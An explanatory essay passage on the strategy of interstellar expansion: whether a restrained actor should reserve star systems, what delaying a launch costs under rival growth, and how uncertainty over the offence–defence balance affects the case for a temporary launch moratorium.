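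### Claims reserved for later

A restrained actor might want to keep its 99 extra systems empty until it has decided what to do with them. The deep seabed has a similar arrangement. A company that wants to mine metal nodules in international waters has to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then sets half aside for developing countries or for its own future use. But the United States never joined the treaty behind this system, and in 2025 it moved to license seabed mining under its own law.

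Easy defense makes a claim to an unoccupied system harder to enforce, because an intruder that settles the system and builds up its industry becomes as hard to remove as a rightful owner. The restrained actor would face the same problem if it let its neighbors use the systems in return for a promise to hand them over later. If they broke the promise, they could defend those systems as easily as the restrained actor defends its own.

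The actor could station machines in each reserved system and have them use only the resources they need to keep others out. Forethought estimates that sending them would take little energy. The machines would have to do some building once they arrived, because according to Hanson a system must be at least moderately developed to repel invaders. The actor would also be taking territory, so it would no longer be restrained. But it could leave nearly all the resources untouched while it decided, which may be the closest it can get to waiting without losing its share.

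### What a delay costs

If everyone waits together, the loss is tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that cosmic expansion puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. A shared pause of 1,000 years would therefore lose about one galaxy in 5 million, or some 4,000 out of 20 billion.

An actor that waits alone can lose far more. Suppose the nine expansionist actors start doubling their holdings while the tenth waits, and the tenth then joins in at the same pace until the 1,000 systems are full.

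| Doublings the tenth actor misses | Systems it ends with |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 53 |
| 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 6 | 2 |

If the tenth actor delays for a century while its rivals double every thousand years, it ends up with 94 systems instead of 100. If its rivals double every ten years, they take every unclaimed system within 70 years.

Waiting early on may be safer than this suggests. In two cases Hanson could solve, even settlers who care only about staying at the frontier do best to wait to launch until growth at home has slowed, because a larger economy lets them send more ships later. A restrained actor would lose nothing by waiting while its most eager rivals also had reason to wait.

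Better ships could also make up for a late start. A ship that leaves 100 years late at 99 percent of the speed of light overtakes one traveling at 90 percent after about 1,000 light-years, a short distance compared with the billions of light-years within reach. This works only if the rival doesn't get the faster design too. A rival that had the design could send an improved ship from home or transmit the plans to its colonies.

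### Choosing before anyone knows the balance

Nobody has fought a war between stars, so actors may have to choose before they know k. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave perhaps an 80 percent chance that defense has the advantage in space, and concluded that leaving locust-like actors alone would lose around 20 percent of the future's expected value.

That estimate leaves out the unclaimed systems such actors could take. If one of ten equally fast expanders is locust-like, it ends with a tenth of the systems even under strong defense. If it takes everything under weak defense, and the chance of weak defense is 20 percent, the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 percent + 0.2 × 100 percent, or 28 percent.

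The same odds apply to the tenth actor's choice. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that k is above 999 and a 20 percent chance that conquest is easy and one actor wins everything. If the tenth actor stays home, it has an 80 percent chance of survival. If it expands, it also has a one-in-ten chance of being the winner when conquest is easy, which raises its chance of survival to 82 percent. But its expected holding rises from 0.8 systems to 100. An actor that only wants to survive therefore loses little by staying home, while one that cares how most of the universe is used loses almost everything.

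This changes if k might lie between 9 and 999. In that range, an actor with 100 systems could hold out against the other nine actors combined, but an actor with one system could not. If half of the 80 percent belongs there, an actor that stays home has only a 40 percent chance of surviving an attack by all nine, while one that expands still has an 82 percent chance. To justify staying home, an actor therefore needs to know whether k is closer to 10 or to 1,000, not just that defense has the advantage.

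A temporary agreement not to launch is the most attractive policy while k is unknown. It would prevent a war if conquest takes few resources, avoid spending on arms if the balance is nearly even, and leave time to divide the systems fairly if defense is strong. By Ord's figures, even a pause of a few centuries would sacrifice almost nothing.

But an authority that could stop every launch would be dangerous. Carlsmith warns that attempts to constrain competition could end in totalitarian rule or stagnation. Easy defense would also make a tyranny that had spread to other stars very hard to remove. A ban with a fixed end date and inspectors from every side would carry less of this risk than a permanent world authority, though whoever ran the inspections might still refuse to give them up.

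Without an agreement, a restrained actor could build ships and keep them at home until a rival launches. If rivals double every ten years, an actor that noticed the launch within a year and responded immediately would still end with about 94 systems. It would have to watch its rivals closely enough to notice in time, and launching would mean giving up restraint. The rivals might also see the waiting fleet as a reason to launch first.
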